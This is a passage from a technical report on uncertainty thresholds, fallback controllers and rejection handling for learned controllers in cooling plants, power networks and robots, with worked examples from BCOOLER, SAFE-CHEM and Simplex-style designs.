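where Φ(α) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than α standard deviations above its mean. A threshold of 0.5% corresponds to an α of about 2.58. With a limit of 45°F and a σ of 1.5°F, the predicted peak would have to be 41.1°F or lower.

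An operator who has already chosen α can also work backwards from Chow's rule to find the ratio of violation cost to fallback cost that would justify that choice.

| Margin α | Violation probability of an action that just passes | Cost ratio V/F that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 740 |

A margin of one standard deviation would suit a plant in which a violation is only about six times as bad as a step of fallback control. Luo and colleagues ran BCOOLER with this margin (α = 1), but the risk it allowed was not necessarily 16%. The real risk could be higher because σ measures only the disagreement between networks, or lower because many accepted actions were probably well inside their limits.

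The assumption of a bell curve matters much more at 0.5% than at 16%, because rare extremes depend on the shape of the distribution's tail. If the shape is unknown, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the outcome exceeds μ + ασ with probability at most 1/(1 + α²). This bound is 13% at an α of 2.58, and lowering it to 0.5% would take a margin of about 14 standard deviations. Few distributions need a margin nearly that large, but a chiller that sometimes trips could produce a much heavier tail than a bell curve. A plant with enough records can avoid the assumption by using conformal prediction, which needs at least 199 calibration records for a 0.5% miss rate.

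### Many limits at once

Small risks add up across BCOOLER's 24 limits, as they did for the 95% bounds. If an action is right at the edge of all 24 margins and violations are independent, a 0.5% risk per limit gives about an 11% chance of violating at least one. With a margin of one standard deviation per limit, that chance is about 98%. Few actions would be that close to every limit, but a threshold set for one limit can't serve as the threshold for the whole plant.

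Engineers who plan how electricity networks operate have studied this problem closely, because a network has a voltage limit at every connection point and a current limit on every line. A common approach uses Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of violating at least one limit is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total risk within ε, the engineer allows each of k limits a risk of ε/k. With 24 limits and a total of 0.5%, each gets about 0.02%, and the margin rises from 2.58 to 3.53 standard deviations.

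This is safe but often stricter than necessary. *Joint Chance Constraints in AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) describes the results as very conservative, and *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) explains that they are most conservative when only a few limits are ever at risk or when some of them fail together. If all 24 sensors measured the same water, they would all fail at once, and the true total risk would be 0.02% instead of the permitted 0.5%.

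The shares don't have to be equal. As *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains, any division is safe as long as the risks add up to no more than the total. If the process ever comes close to only two of the 24 limits, each of those could get 0.24%, leaving 0.02% for the other 22 together. The margin on those two limits would then be about 2.8 standard deviations.

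*Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* avoids the division by using one safety multiplier for all the limits and searching for the value that gives the desired total risk. A larger multiplier always means fewer violations, so the program can try a value halfway between one that is too small and one that is too large, count the violations, and repeat with the half that contains the answer. A cooling plant would need a good simulator for this, since its records don't show the results of actions that a different multiplier would have allowed.

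If each violation causes separate damage, the expected cost is the sum of pᵢVᵢ over the limits, where pᵢ is the probability of violating limit i and Vᵢ is the cost of that violation. This sum is correct whether or not violations tend to occur together, so the probability of violating at least one limit may not be needed. That probability matters when any single violation has the same consequence, such as shutting down the plant.

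### A threshold learned from bad states

Chow's rule can't directly supply the threshold when a filter uses a measure of disagreement instead of a violation probability. In the simulation study *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (September 2026), Zhang sets the threshold by looking at scores in situations where the learned controller is known to perform badly.

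The study concerns distribution networks, the part of the electricity grid that carries power from substations to customers. The controller sets the output of diesel generators, charges and discharges batteries, and adjusts the transformers and capacitor banks that regulate voltage. Its goal is to keep operating costs low without breaking voltage limits or overloading the lines. The fallback tests use the larger of two simulated networks, which has 907 connection points, and each action has 286 components. Each episode covers one day in 24 hourly steps.

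#### The uncertainty score

A policy network proposes a single action, and an ensemble of other networks, called critics, judges it. Each critic predicts a whole distribution for the return, meaning the long-term total of rewards, with penalties for broken limits already subtracted. The program runs every critic several times with Monte Carlo dropout, which gives B predicted distributions. With Q_b(τ) for the τ quantile of distribution b, and Q̄(τ) for the average of these quantiles over all B, the score is

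EU = (1/B) Σ_b ∫ [Q_b(τ) − Q̄(τ)]² dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

EU stands for epistemic uncertainty. It is the average squared distance between each predicted distribution and their common average.

Unlike BCOOLER's standard deviation, this score also reflects disagreement about how variable the outcome will be. Suppose two critics both predict a median return of −17. One puts the 10% and 90% quantiles at −18 and −16, and the other puts them at −22 and −12. Averaged across the two critics, the three quantiles are −20, −17 and −14, so each critic differs from these averages by 2, 0 and 2. Over these three points the score is about 2.7, even though comparing the medians would show no disagreement.

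Zhang measures aleatoric uncertainty separately, as the average variance of the predicted distributions, and doesn't use it to trigger the fallback. If all the critics predict the same wide spread of outcomes for an action, epistemic uncertainty (EU) stays low and the action goes ahead. The only protection against such risky actions is the penalty for breaking limits during training.

#### The threshold and the fallback

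The threshold comes from simulated days that played no part in training:

1. Create difficult days by changing the demand, solar output and prices, for instance with load surges or sudden cloud.
2. Compare the learned policy with a reference policy on the same states. Calculate how much more it incurs in constraint costs (penalties for broken limits), and how much less reward it earns.
3. Keep the critical states, those where the shortfall is more than three times what the designer considers acceptable.
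4. Calculate EU for the policy's action in each critical state.
5. Choose a miss tolerance ε, and set the threshold at the ε quantile of these scores.

With 200 critical states and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold would be roughly the 20th lowest score, so the filter would catch about 180 of the states. A lower tolerance lowers the threshold and increases use of the fallback.

In operation, the program calculates EU for each proposed action. If the score reaches the threshold, an optimization program takes over for that step. It uses equations for the network to find the cheapest settings that satisfy that hour's limits, without planning for later hours.

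#### Closed-loop results

At a miss tolerance of 10%, the fallback ran in 75.8% of the held-out episodes. It removed 94.0% of the gap in constraint costs between the learned policy and the reference in critical states, and 90.7% of the gap in reward. At a tolerance of 20%, it ran in 61.5% of the episodes and removed 88.0% of the constraint-cost gap. Tightening the tolerance from 20% to 10% therefore halved the remaining constraint-cost gap, from 12% to 6%, but the fallback ran in another 14% of episodes.

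Any filter that used the fallback this often would produce some of this improvement. Using the fallback in a random 75.8% of episodes would remove at most about 76% of the gap on average. The uncertainty score therefore adds at least 18 percentage points, or 26 points at the 20% tolerance, assuming both percentages refer to the same episodes. Zhang does not report a comparison with random selection.

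A second test, without a threshold, ranked unfamiliar episodes by EU and gave the fallback a growing share of them, starting with the highest scores. The most expensive outcomes became steadily rarer as that share grew. Again, some decline would be expected even with a random order, because the fallback does better than the policy in these conditions.

The learned controller hands over to the fallback in three-quarters of the held-out episodes, which would make it of doubtful use if the rate were the same on ordinary days. The held-out episodes appear to be stress scenarios, so the ordinary rate is probably much lower, but the study doesn't report it. The study also doesn't report how much more the fallback costs on an ordinary day, which is needed to apply Chow's rule. In the critical states, the fallback also recovered most of the lost reward, so switching there lowered operating costs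 as well as improving safety.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

Zhang compared EU with four simpler novelty detectors, which measure how far the policy network's internal features are from those seen in training. The first comparison used AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random ordinary one, which ranges from 0.5 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. The second used rank correlation, which is 1 if a score puts episodes in order of the harm done and 0 if there is no relation.

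| Score | Detecting unfamiliar episodes (AUROC) | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ensembles of 5 to 11 critics | 0.971–0.986 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The simple detectors were almost as good at spotting unfamiliar episodes, and the best of them beat an ensemble of seven critics. But they were close to useless for ranking the episodes by harm, and their correlations with constraint cost varied widely from one trained model to another.

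The likely reason is that these detectors measure only distance from the training data, and many unfamiliar conditions are harmless. EU measures how much the critics disagree about the long-term return, so an unfamiliar condition raises it mainly when they disagree about its consequences. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) addresses the same problem in robotics with a method that raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the robot's proposed actions are also uncertain.

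For a rejection threshold, ranking days by harm matters more than detecting novelty. If a plant can afford to use the fallback on only 20% of unfamiliar days, it should use it on the worst ones. But EU's correlations of 0.61 and 0.46 are far from perfect, and the study doesn't test the simple detectors as triggers for the fallback. A plant whose fallback is cheap to run could reasonably use a simple detector and switch to the fallback on every unfamiliar day.

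### A separate threshold for each trained model

Zhang calibrates the threshold separately for every trained model because raw EU values aren't comparable between models. Suppose one ensemble scores critical states from 4 to 9, and another, trained on the same data, scores them from 0.5 to 1.2. A threshold of 4 copied from the first to the second would never trigger the fallback.

Several features of the design make such differences likely. The critics start from random weights. Their training also includes a term that rewards disagreement, to keep them from converging on the same prediction, so the spread of their predictions depends partly on how strongly the designer weights that term. EU is also measured in squared units of return, so if the designer doubled all the rewards and penalties and the critics' predictions doubled with them, EU would be four times as large.

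CLUE's thresholds also differed between cities for the same tolerated error, but Zhang's problem arises even within one network when the team retrains the model. A controller like BCOOLER, which retrains daily, would need to recalibrate such a threshold every day. The program can automate this by keeping a fixed set of critical states and rescoring them with each new model. It should also check periodically that these states are still critical, because a retrained policy may handle some of them well and fail in others.

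### Where examples of bad states come from

Zhang's rule needs examples of failure, and a stricter miss tolerance needs more of them. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calculate how many in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, a robotics paper by a different team from BCOOLER's. With n unsafe examples, their method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it raises the alarm almost all the time. Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate takes at least 20 examples, and they found that about 30 gave good results with few false alarms. By the same formula, a 0.5% miss rate takes at least 200, and preferably about 300.

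The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty score is poor, though a poor score causes more false alarms. It requires new unsafe states to be exchangeable with the old ones, and it applies to the miss rate averaged over possible sets of examples. If a plant sets its threshold at the lowest score among 30 independent unsafe states, the expected miss rate is 1/31, or about 3%, but there is a 21% chance that the threshold misses more than 5% of unsafe states. By the standard bound in the paper, showing with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold misses fewer than 5% would take about 600 examples.

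Thirty bad states may be hard to find in a plant that runs well. Zhan and colleagues saw no breach of their main temperature limit in over 2,000 hours of learned control. Consecutive readings from one incident share a cause, so they don't count as separate examples. An operator who counts each bad day as one example needs 30 bad days, which would be good reason to change the controller rather than the threshold.

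Zhang uses a simulator, which can produce as many failures as the designer likes, but only of the kinds someone thought to simulate. The method also needs a reference policy to show how well the plant could have done in each state. Such a policy is easier to obtain for an electricity network with known equations than for an ageing chiller plant. Operators could instead get more examples by counting near misses, such as any peak within 1°F of the limit. However, the miss rate would then apply to near misses, and the score might behave differently in a real failure.

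Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, use trial runs in new conditions to calibrate the point at which a fallback takes over, before the system is put to use there. The guarantee covers a whole run rather than a single step. In their simulation, an aircraft steers along a runway using a camera and a network trained on clear mornings. When rain begins, the network's position estimates fail, and without a fallback the aircraft leaves the runway in all 20 runs shown. Calibrating the fallback took far fewer samples than retraining the network would have. A plant could schedule similar trials before its first winter under learned control, but it can't be allowed to fail repeatedly to generate data, the way a simulated aircraft can.

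Many robotics researchers therefore set the threshold from successful runs alone. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest smoothed score in each normal run and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of normal runs exceed it. In a plant, a share of 5% would mean an unnecessary handover on about one normal day in 20. According to the paper, wear and sensor drift weaken this guarantee, and both are common in cooling plants.

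A threshold set this way limits false alarms but does not guarantee that failures will be detected. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that such a guarantee requires either failure data or assumptions about what unfamiliar situations look like. If failures score no higher than normal operation, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate will catch only about 5% of them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) instead calibrates a robot's threshold on actions that spilled a bottle, which limits missed failures but does not limit false alarms.

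With examples of both successes and failures, a designer can set a limit for each type of error. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests every possible threshold against a maximum false-alarm rate and a maximum rate of missed or late detections. If no threshold meets both limits, the method selects none. The designer then needs a better uncertainty score or more examples, because moving the threshold would only reduce one type of error by increasing the other.

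## What happens after an action is rejected

A plant keeps running after the filter rejects an action, so some setting has to apply for the next few minutes. The controller can take the next-best action that passed, hold the last setpoints, hand over to a fallback controller, ask an operator, or stop the equipment. Each of these is safe only in some conditions.

### Taking the next-best action

A controller that ranks a list of candidate actions, as BCOOLER does, automatically takes the next-best action when one is rejected. This is safe when confidence is low for particular actions, such as running a pump at an untried speed, and the list also contains well-tried ones.

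Choosing another action from the candidates that pass is less safe when the whole situation is unfamiliar, because the networks may agree on a few candidates by chance. Counting the candidates that pass can reveal this. If 60,000 of 100,000 pass on a normal afternoon and only 12 pass today, the drop is a good reason to use the fallback instead.

### When no action passes

Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER sometimes had no candidate actions left, because in some conditions no action satisfied all 59 of its action constraints. Facility managers had chosen some of the values in these constraints, and they had never had to write their requirements as exact inequalities. When no candidates remained, control returned to the building's rule-based program. The team then identified the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them.

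In a hypothetical example, one constraint requires two cooling towers whenever the outside air is above 80°F, and another forbids running more towers than chillers. Each is reasonable on its own, but no action satisfies both on a hot morning with one chiller running.

The rule-based program could still act because it didn't have to follow BCOOLER's constraints. When Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers' decisions, they found on several occasions that the rule-based program took actions BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, and they relaxed those constraints. If a fallback has to pass the same checks as the learned controller, it may also have no allowed action when the learned controller has none.

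The safety margin rule can also reject every candidate. BCOOLER predicts the highest temperature reading over a period that starts now. If the limit is 45°F and the water is already at 45.5°F, an accurate prediction is at least 45.5°F for every candidate, even the one that would cool the water fastest. Operators need a separate rule to use the learned controller in this situation, such as choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted temperature at the end of the period. But the model's training data probably includes few such situations, so the conventional program may be the better choice.

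Engineers can tell these cases apart by logging how many candidates remain after each check. If none remain before the networks make any predictions, the action constraints conflict, and more training data won't help.

### Holding the last setpoints

When demand is steady, holding is a reasonable response to a brief problem, such as a late message from the cloud. The local control loops keep working, and the equipment avoids an unnecessary change.

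Keeping the current settings after an action is rejected can be dangerous while the load is rising, because a chiller at full capacity can't hold its setpoint. If two chillers are at full capacity and heat enters a loop of 50 cubic metres of water 200 kW faster than they remove it, the water warms by 1°C about every 17 minutes. After an hour on the same settings, it is more than 3°C warmer, and warmer still if the load has kept rising.

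A held setting therefore needs an expiry time. *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics* (2026) treats a retained plan as safe only for a stated interval and requires the backup to be ready before the interval ends. If the plant in the example can tolerate 1°C of warming and a third chiller takes five minutes to start, the plant can hold its setting for at most 12 minutes, which allows two five-minute steps. A second rejection during that time shouldn't reset the expiry time.

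### Handing over while the fallback can still recover

Many designs for handling rejected actions follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe with a simpler, verified one. A decision module switches between them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues stress in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) that the module has to switch before the system reaches a state where the simpler controller's guarantees no longer hold.

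Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, tested this idea on a simulated rover whose fallback begins by braking. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. It must also stay 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the team adds 0.01 metres for blind spots between the sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore has to take over while the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

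Cooling water can also get too hot for chillers to restart. DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels* describes a Microsoft outage in Sydney in August 2023, though it does not link the outage to a learned controller. A voltage dip shut down the chillers, and 13 of them failed to restart automatically. Staff went up to the roofs to restart them by hand, but by the time they reached the last five, the water was so hot that the chillers' self-protection blocked a restart. A fallback controller that took over at that moment would not have been able to restart those five either.

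*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to decide when the fallback takes over. The method is to start with the states from which the fallback can recover, then subtract a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts. For example, suppose a plant's chillers won't start in water above 60°F, the water can warm by 0.5°F per minute, and the controller acts every five minutes. If a chiller takes four minutes to start, the fallback has to take over by 60 − 0.5 × (5 + 4), or 55.5°F.

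The decision module also needs to check whether the fallback can still take over from the plant's current state, because a confidence filter doesn't measure this. A learned controller can assign high confidence to an action, even a correct one, that takes the plant into a state the fallback can't handle.

One fallback may not suit all conditions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses several, each able to recover the system from a different set of states. The method allows a proposed action if at least one fallback could recover the system from the resulting state, and otherwise switches to the fallback that recovers it fastest. A cooling plant could similarly keep one set of rules for running the chillers and another for cold weather, when outside air can cool the water without the chillers.

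The fallback's time horizon matters too. The fallback in Zhang's electricity network plans only for the current hour, so it could empty a battery that the network will need in the evening.

### Preventing rapid switching

After a handover, the fallback controller often brings the plant back to familiar conditions, and the learned controller's confidence recovers. If it regains control immediately, it may propose the same low-confidence action again, and the two controllers can alternate every few minutes.

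Jäger and colleagues prevent rapid switching between the learned controller and the fallback with a dwell time, a minimum period that the fallback stays in control. *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee* (2021) uses a similar "non-action" period and lengthens it over time. Phan and colleagues instead set a stricter condition for switching back. Their rover returns to learned control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance that triggers the fallback at top speed. In other tests, they simulated the learned controller for several steps and switched back only if those steps wouldn't trigger the fallback again.

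In a cooling plant, the dwell time depends on the slowest equipment. Frequent starts wear out chillers, and BCOOLER's constraints limited each chiller to turning on and off once every two hours. If the fallback runs three chillers where the learned controller would run two, each handover and return starts and stops a machine, so the dwell time should be at least two hours. The effects of a handover also take time to fade, so Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each daily changeover from their energy comparison.

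The changeover between controllers can be gradual. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the sudden switch with a weighted average of the two controllers' outputs. A plant could lower a water setpoint from 48°F to 44°F in four steps of 1°F over about 20 minutes. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer among Google's safety mechanisms but don't explain how it works.

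Averaging doesn't work for settings that must be whole numbers, such as how many chillers are running. It also keeps part of the rejected action in effect during the transition, so an abrupt change is safer than a gradual one if the water is already close to its limit.

### Asking an operator

After rejecting an action, the system can ask an operator, who may know things that no sensor records, such as that a contractor is working on a pump. Asking is safe if the plant can wait for an answer and the operator has enough information to give one. During the wait, the plant needs a safe temporary setting and a deadline after which the fallback takes over if the operator hasn't answered.

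Referring rejected actions to an operator becomes less reliable when it happens often. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, a filter that refers 5% of them sends the operator about 14 a day. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose manual skills, and that problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA therefore recommends mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control.

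In Sydney, three people were available to reset the 13 chillers. Microsoft first increased the night team to seven, but its head of data-centre operations for the region argued that software should have restarted the chillers automatically. The company also changed its restart procedure to begin with the data centres under the heaviest load.

Operators can be more useful in deciding when learned control should resume. If BCOOLER's developers or Trane manually switched BCOOLER off, Trane had to switch it back on. Requiring a manual restart gives people time to find the cause, but a plant that loses learned control on Friday evening may run without it all weekend.

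### Stopping safely

Stopping is a safe response to a rejected action only if the system is safe once stopped. A rover can safely brake in an empty yard, but a data centre that stops its chillers while the servers are running will overheat. In Sydney, Microsoft shut down servers to reduce the heat, and staff could restart the chillers once the water had cooled enough. A safe stop for a data centre therefore has to reduce the computing load as well.

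Stopping also can't undo earlier actions. In a second test by Phan and colleagues, a simulated artificial pancreas gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its fallback turns off the pump. Turning off the pump doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the decision module has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

### SAFE-CHEM, a laboratory robot with a backup

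Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, tested a complete system that switches to a backup when a learned controller is uncertain. The system controls a robot arm that handles vials and beakers in a chemistry laboratory. The arm's three tasks are lifting an object, moving it from one instrument to another, and inserting a vial into a rack.

For each task, a person recorded ten demonstrations in simulation, and software expanded these into 4,000. The team trained 15 neural networks to imitate them, each on a random quarter of the data. The arm carries out the average of the networks' proposed actions, and the variance of those actions measures uncertainty.

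#### How the switch works

Each action has seven components, and each component has its own threshold. The thresholds were set at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the variances from successful runs. The 90th percentile is the most cautious choice because it gives the lowest threshold.

Even in a successful run, about 10% of the readings exceed the 90% threshold, so switching at the first high reading would cause frequent false alarms. The program instead checks the latest nine or ten steps, depending on the task. It flags a component if at least eight readings in those steps exceed the threshold, and switches to the backup if it flags more than two components.

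The team tested different counts on successful and failed runs, scored each from 0 to 1 on how well it caught failures without false alarms, and chose eight. A count of eight scored 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the task. A count of one scored 0.67, which is what raising the alarm on every run would score if half the runs failed. The thresholds come only from successful runs, but choosing the count also required failed ones.

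The arm acts 50 times a second, so the window lasts about a fifth of a second. In a cooling plant with five-minute steps, collecting eight high readings would take at least 35 minutes. Such a plant would need a window of far fewer steps, or a safe setting to use while it waits.

The backup is a rule-based program that works through each task in fixed stages. It is slower than the learned policy, but its behaviour is easier to predict.

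#### Results

The team ran 300 simulated attempts for each setting, with objects in random positions. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | One network, no backup | 15 networks, no backup | 15 networks and backup, 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 75.7 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Moving | 67.7 | 83.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 91.0 |
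| Inserting | 21.3 | 42.0 | 68.0 | 64.3 | 59.7 |

The backup improved success in all three tasks. Smaller ensembles sometimes did slightly better, succeeding in 99.3% of lifting attempts with ten networks and 98.3% of moving attempts with five. Insertion benefited most from the cautious threshold, but nearly a third of insertion attempts still failed.

Part of the improvement may come from having a good backup, as in the tests of CLUE and of Zhang's controller. Jones and colleagues don't report how often the backup would have succeeded on its own.

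#### Failures

Jones and colleagues report two failures that a better threshold alone might not fix. In the first, the learned policy put the system into an unrecoverable state without triggering the switch. For example, a vial could end up slightly misplaced in the rack while the networks' outputs differed too little to reach the threshold. In the second, the backup sometimes couldn't reset the vial. The rack supports only the lower half of a vial, so one released at an angle could topple out, after which the backup couldn't complete the task. They suggest adding force sensors to detect a bad insertion earlier.

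Switching to the backup also caused occasional accidents during lifting, when it took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. In the insertion task, the ensemble reduced safety failures (dropped objects or tilts of more than 45 degrees). Adding the backup raised the success rate in that task but did not reduce safety failures further.

All these rates come from simulation. The team also ran the moving task on a real arm but reports no success rate for it. SAFE-CHEM is also a laboratory robot, not a process plant. An arm holding a vial can often pause and lose only time, but heat keeps entering a cooling plant during any pause.

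### The data that a rejection costs

A rejected action produces no data, so the controller may never become confident about it unless similar actions are accepted. The filter can then keep rejecting a harmless action that would save energy.

Control theorists have studied a milder form of this problem. Suppose a controller wants to reduce a temperature error x, and an action of size u changes the error to x + bu. The controller doesn't know b exactly, but estimates it as m with a standard deviation of s. The action that minimizes the expected squared error is

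u = −mx / (m² + s²).

With m = 1, the action removes the whole error when s = 0 but is only a tenth as large when s = 3. The information gained about b grows with u², so the smaller action provides a hundredth as much. A cautious controller can therefore stop learning entirely, which *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls the "turn-off phenomenon". A filter that rejects an action gets no direct information about that action.

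Handing control to a rule-based program also makes the plant's records less varied. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on such records often ignored the proposed action and predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone. Even with an improved design, the model couldn't learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power, so the team switched to training only on BCOOLER's own data.

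#### Learning from rejected actions in simulation

A simulator can predict what some rejected actions would have done. In Phan and colleagues' method, the learned controller keeps proposing actions while the fallback controls the system, and a simulation predicts the next state after each proposal. After about 71,000 training updates, a rover's learned controller proposed an unsafe action in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100 before the updates.

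Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of training a controller to balance a pendulum. One replaced each unsafe action with the fallback's action and trained the controller only on the replacement, so the controller never learned that its own proposals were bad. The resulting controllers proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs. The other method kept the unsafe action as a training example with a large penalty, and its controllers proposed no unsafe actions in testing.

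Phan and colleagues penalized actions that a model had shown to be unsafe. Applying the same penalty to every low-confidence action would be a mistake, because a confidence filter also rejects actions whose effects are unknown. The controller would learn to avoid those actions without evidence that they are harmful. BCOOLER's team also had no accurate simulator of its plants, so it could learn the effects of new actions only by trying them.

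### Exploring on a live plant

The main argument for exploration is that some information can't be obtained any other way. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives the best policy for a class of linear systems whose response to an action is uncertain. This policy adds a random term to its actions when it has too little data and stops once it has enough. Some randomness can therefore be part of good control, even for a controller designed for the worst case. BCOOLER instead explores on a fixed 5% of steps. Old data becomes less useful as a plant's equipment ages and its sensors drift, which is a reason to keep exploring a little.

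Exploration can also quickly save more energy than it wastes. Suppose 20 tests of a new setting waste 10 units of energy each, or 200 in total, and the setting then saves 2 units on a tenth of all steps. With 288 steps a day, it saves about 58 units a day and makes up for the tests in about three and a half days. If the setting is useful only on a few days each summer, making up for the same tests could take years.

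Exploration puts the plant's occupants and equipment at risk. If each of BCOOLER's roughly 14 exploratory actions a day had a 0.5% chance of breaking a limit, exploration would cause about one violation every two weeks. That rate may be acceptable in a shopping centre but not in a hospital.

Deliberate experiments may also bring little benefit. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) describes a simulated batch process in which a controller with perfect knowledge of the plant finished in 9.25 hours. A controller that adapted to incoming data without deliberate experiments took 9.27 hours, so experimenting could have saved little more than a minute. The paper concludes that deliberate experiments were not essential in that case.

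A sensible compromise is to explore when demand is low, spare equipment is available and an operator is on site. The controller can change one setting at a time, in small steps, so that each result reduces the uncertainty about the next step. It would avoid any setting from which the fallback couldn't recover the plant if the prediction were badly wrong, even if that setting might save energy.

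## Cases where the controller is confident and wrong

A confidence filter can reject an action only if the uncertainty estimate is high. When all the networks agree on a badly wrong prediction, the filter passes the action to the equipment without triggering any of the responses to a rejection. This happened in SAFE-CHEM when the robot arm left a vial slightly misplaced and its networks' predictions were too similar to trigger the backup.

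Luo and colleagues describe several kinds of error in BCOOLER's models, sensor data and constraints. They don't report how much the ten networks disagreed in each case, so the explanations below for why the uncertainty would stay low are mostly inferences. Numerical examples without a cited source are hypothetical.

### Models that ignore the action

BCOOLER's developers found through sensitivity tests that their early models ignored the proposed action. In each test, they changed one setting and kept the rest fixed. When they reduced the number of running chillers in a record from two to one, the prediction didn't change.

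The learned controller could be confident and wrong because the rule-based controller's records were repetitive. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the same lack of variety in data-centre logs, where safety and operational constraints limit experimentation.

A model can ignore the action and still do well on a standard accuracy test. Suppose 98% of records use one pump setting and the other 2% use a setting that adds 50 kW. A model that responds correctly to the setting has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 kW. A model that ignores the setting has an error of √(10² + 0.02 × 50²), or about 12 kW. This is only slightly worse, but the second model is useless for choosing between the two settings.

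A model can learn the wrong effect even from data with varied actions. If the rules start a third pump whenever the load is high, the load and the number of pumps rise together, and the model can attribute the extra power to either one. Luo and colleagues suspected that such correlations kept their model from learning the effect of the condenser water pumps.

If the predictions of all ten networks don't depend on the action, their standard deviation is the same for every candidate, so BCOOLER's safety margin rule would keep all 100,000 candidates or discard them all. In familiar weather the networks would probably agree, so the rule would keep every candidate and the program would choose almost at random. If the predictions depend weakly on the action, the selection effect makes the problem worse, because the program picks whichever candidate benefits most from small errors.

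An ensemble can avoid this failure if training leaves the weights on the action inputs close to their random starting values, because the networks' predictions for untried actions will then differ widely. An engineer can check for the failure by logging how much the predictions vary from one candidate action to another. If predicted power varies by only a few kilowatts between one chiller and three, the model is probably ignoring the number of chillers.

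#### Wrong effects in simulated tasks

A model can also mispredict the effect of an action. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compares the predicted effects of actions with their actual effects in a simulator. In one test, five sizes of a model that controls a running robot all predicted the reward well, but they differed widely in how well they predicted the robot's motion. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward and the worst at predicting motion, and its running performance collapsed.

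In a second test, three models of another type predicted how short changes to the robot's actions would affect its speed five steps later. Their predictions were less accurate than assuming the changes had no effect. Five models of a third type made milder errors, so not all models fail this badly. These results come from simple simulated robots, but they support Wang and colleagues' warning that a plausible prediction doesn't show that a model has learned what actions do.

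#### Remedies and their gaps

Luo and colleagues first cut the networks' inputs to 50 of the 176 available readings. For each group of predictions, they started with the few settings that directly affect it, then added a handful of informative sensor readings unlikely to be confused with the effect of an action. Average prediction error sometimes rose, but they accepted this because the model responded more correctly to actions. They then trained only on BCOOLER's own records, which contained more varied settings.

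These remedies don't help with settings that BCOOLER never controlled. Hand-written rules chose the number of chillers and started extra ones in hot weather, so even BCOOLER's records may not separate the effect of an extra chiller from the effect of the heat. Dropping 126 readings is also risky, because one of them might be the only sign of an unusual fault.

A physical model can force the prediction to respond to the action. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) tested this approach on a Swiss apartment with two bedrooms and a living room, using three years of data. Each room's predicted temperature is the sum of two parts. A neural network calculates one part from the sunshine and the time. The other part, E, follows a heat balance. For a heated room with one neighbouring room, it is

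E_{k+1} = E_k + a·u_k − b(T_k − T_k^out) − c(T_k − T_k^next),

where k counts time steps, u is the heating power, T is the room's temperature, and T^out and T^next are the temperatures outdoors and next door. The program learns the logarithms of a, b and c, which keeps all three positive. As long as b + c stays below 1, more heating always raises the predicted temperature. When the team fitted a purely linear version by ordinary least squares, some of the parameters contradicted the physics.

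An earlier model of the same type, in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021), behaved as expected when tested with different heating schedules. Its predicted temperatures rose above those for an unheated room as soon as the heating came on, and the gap closed slowly after the heating went off.

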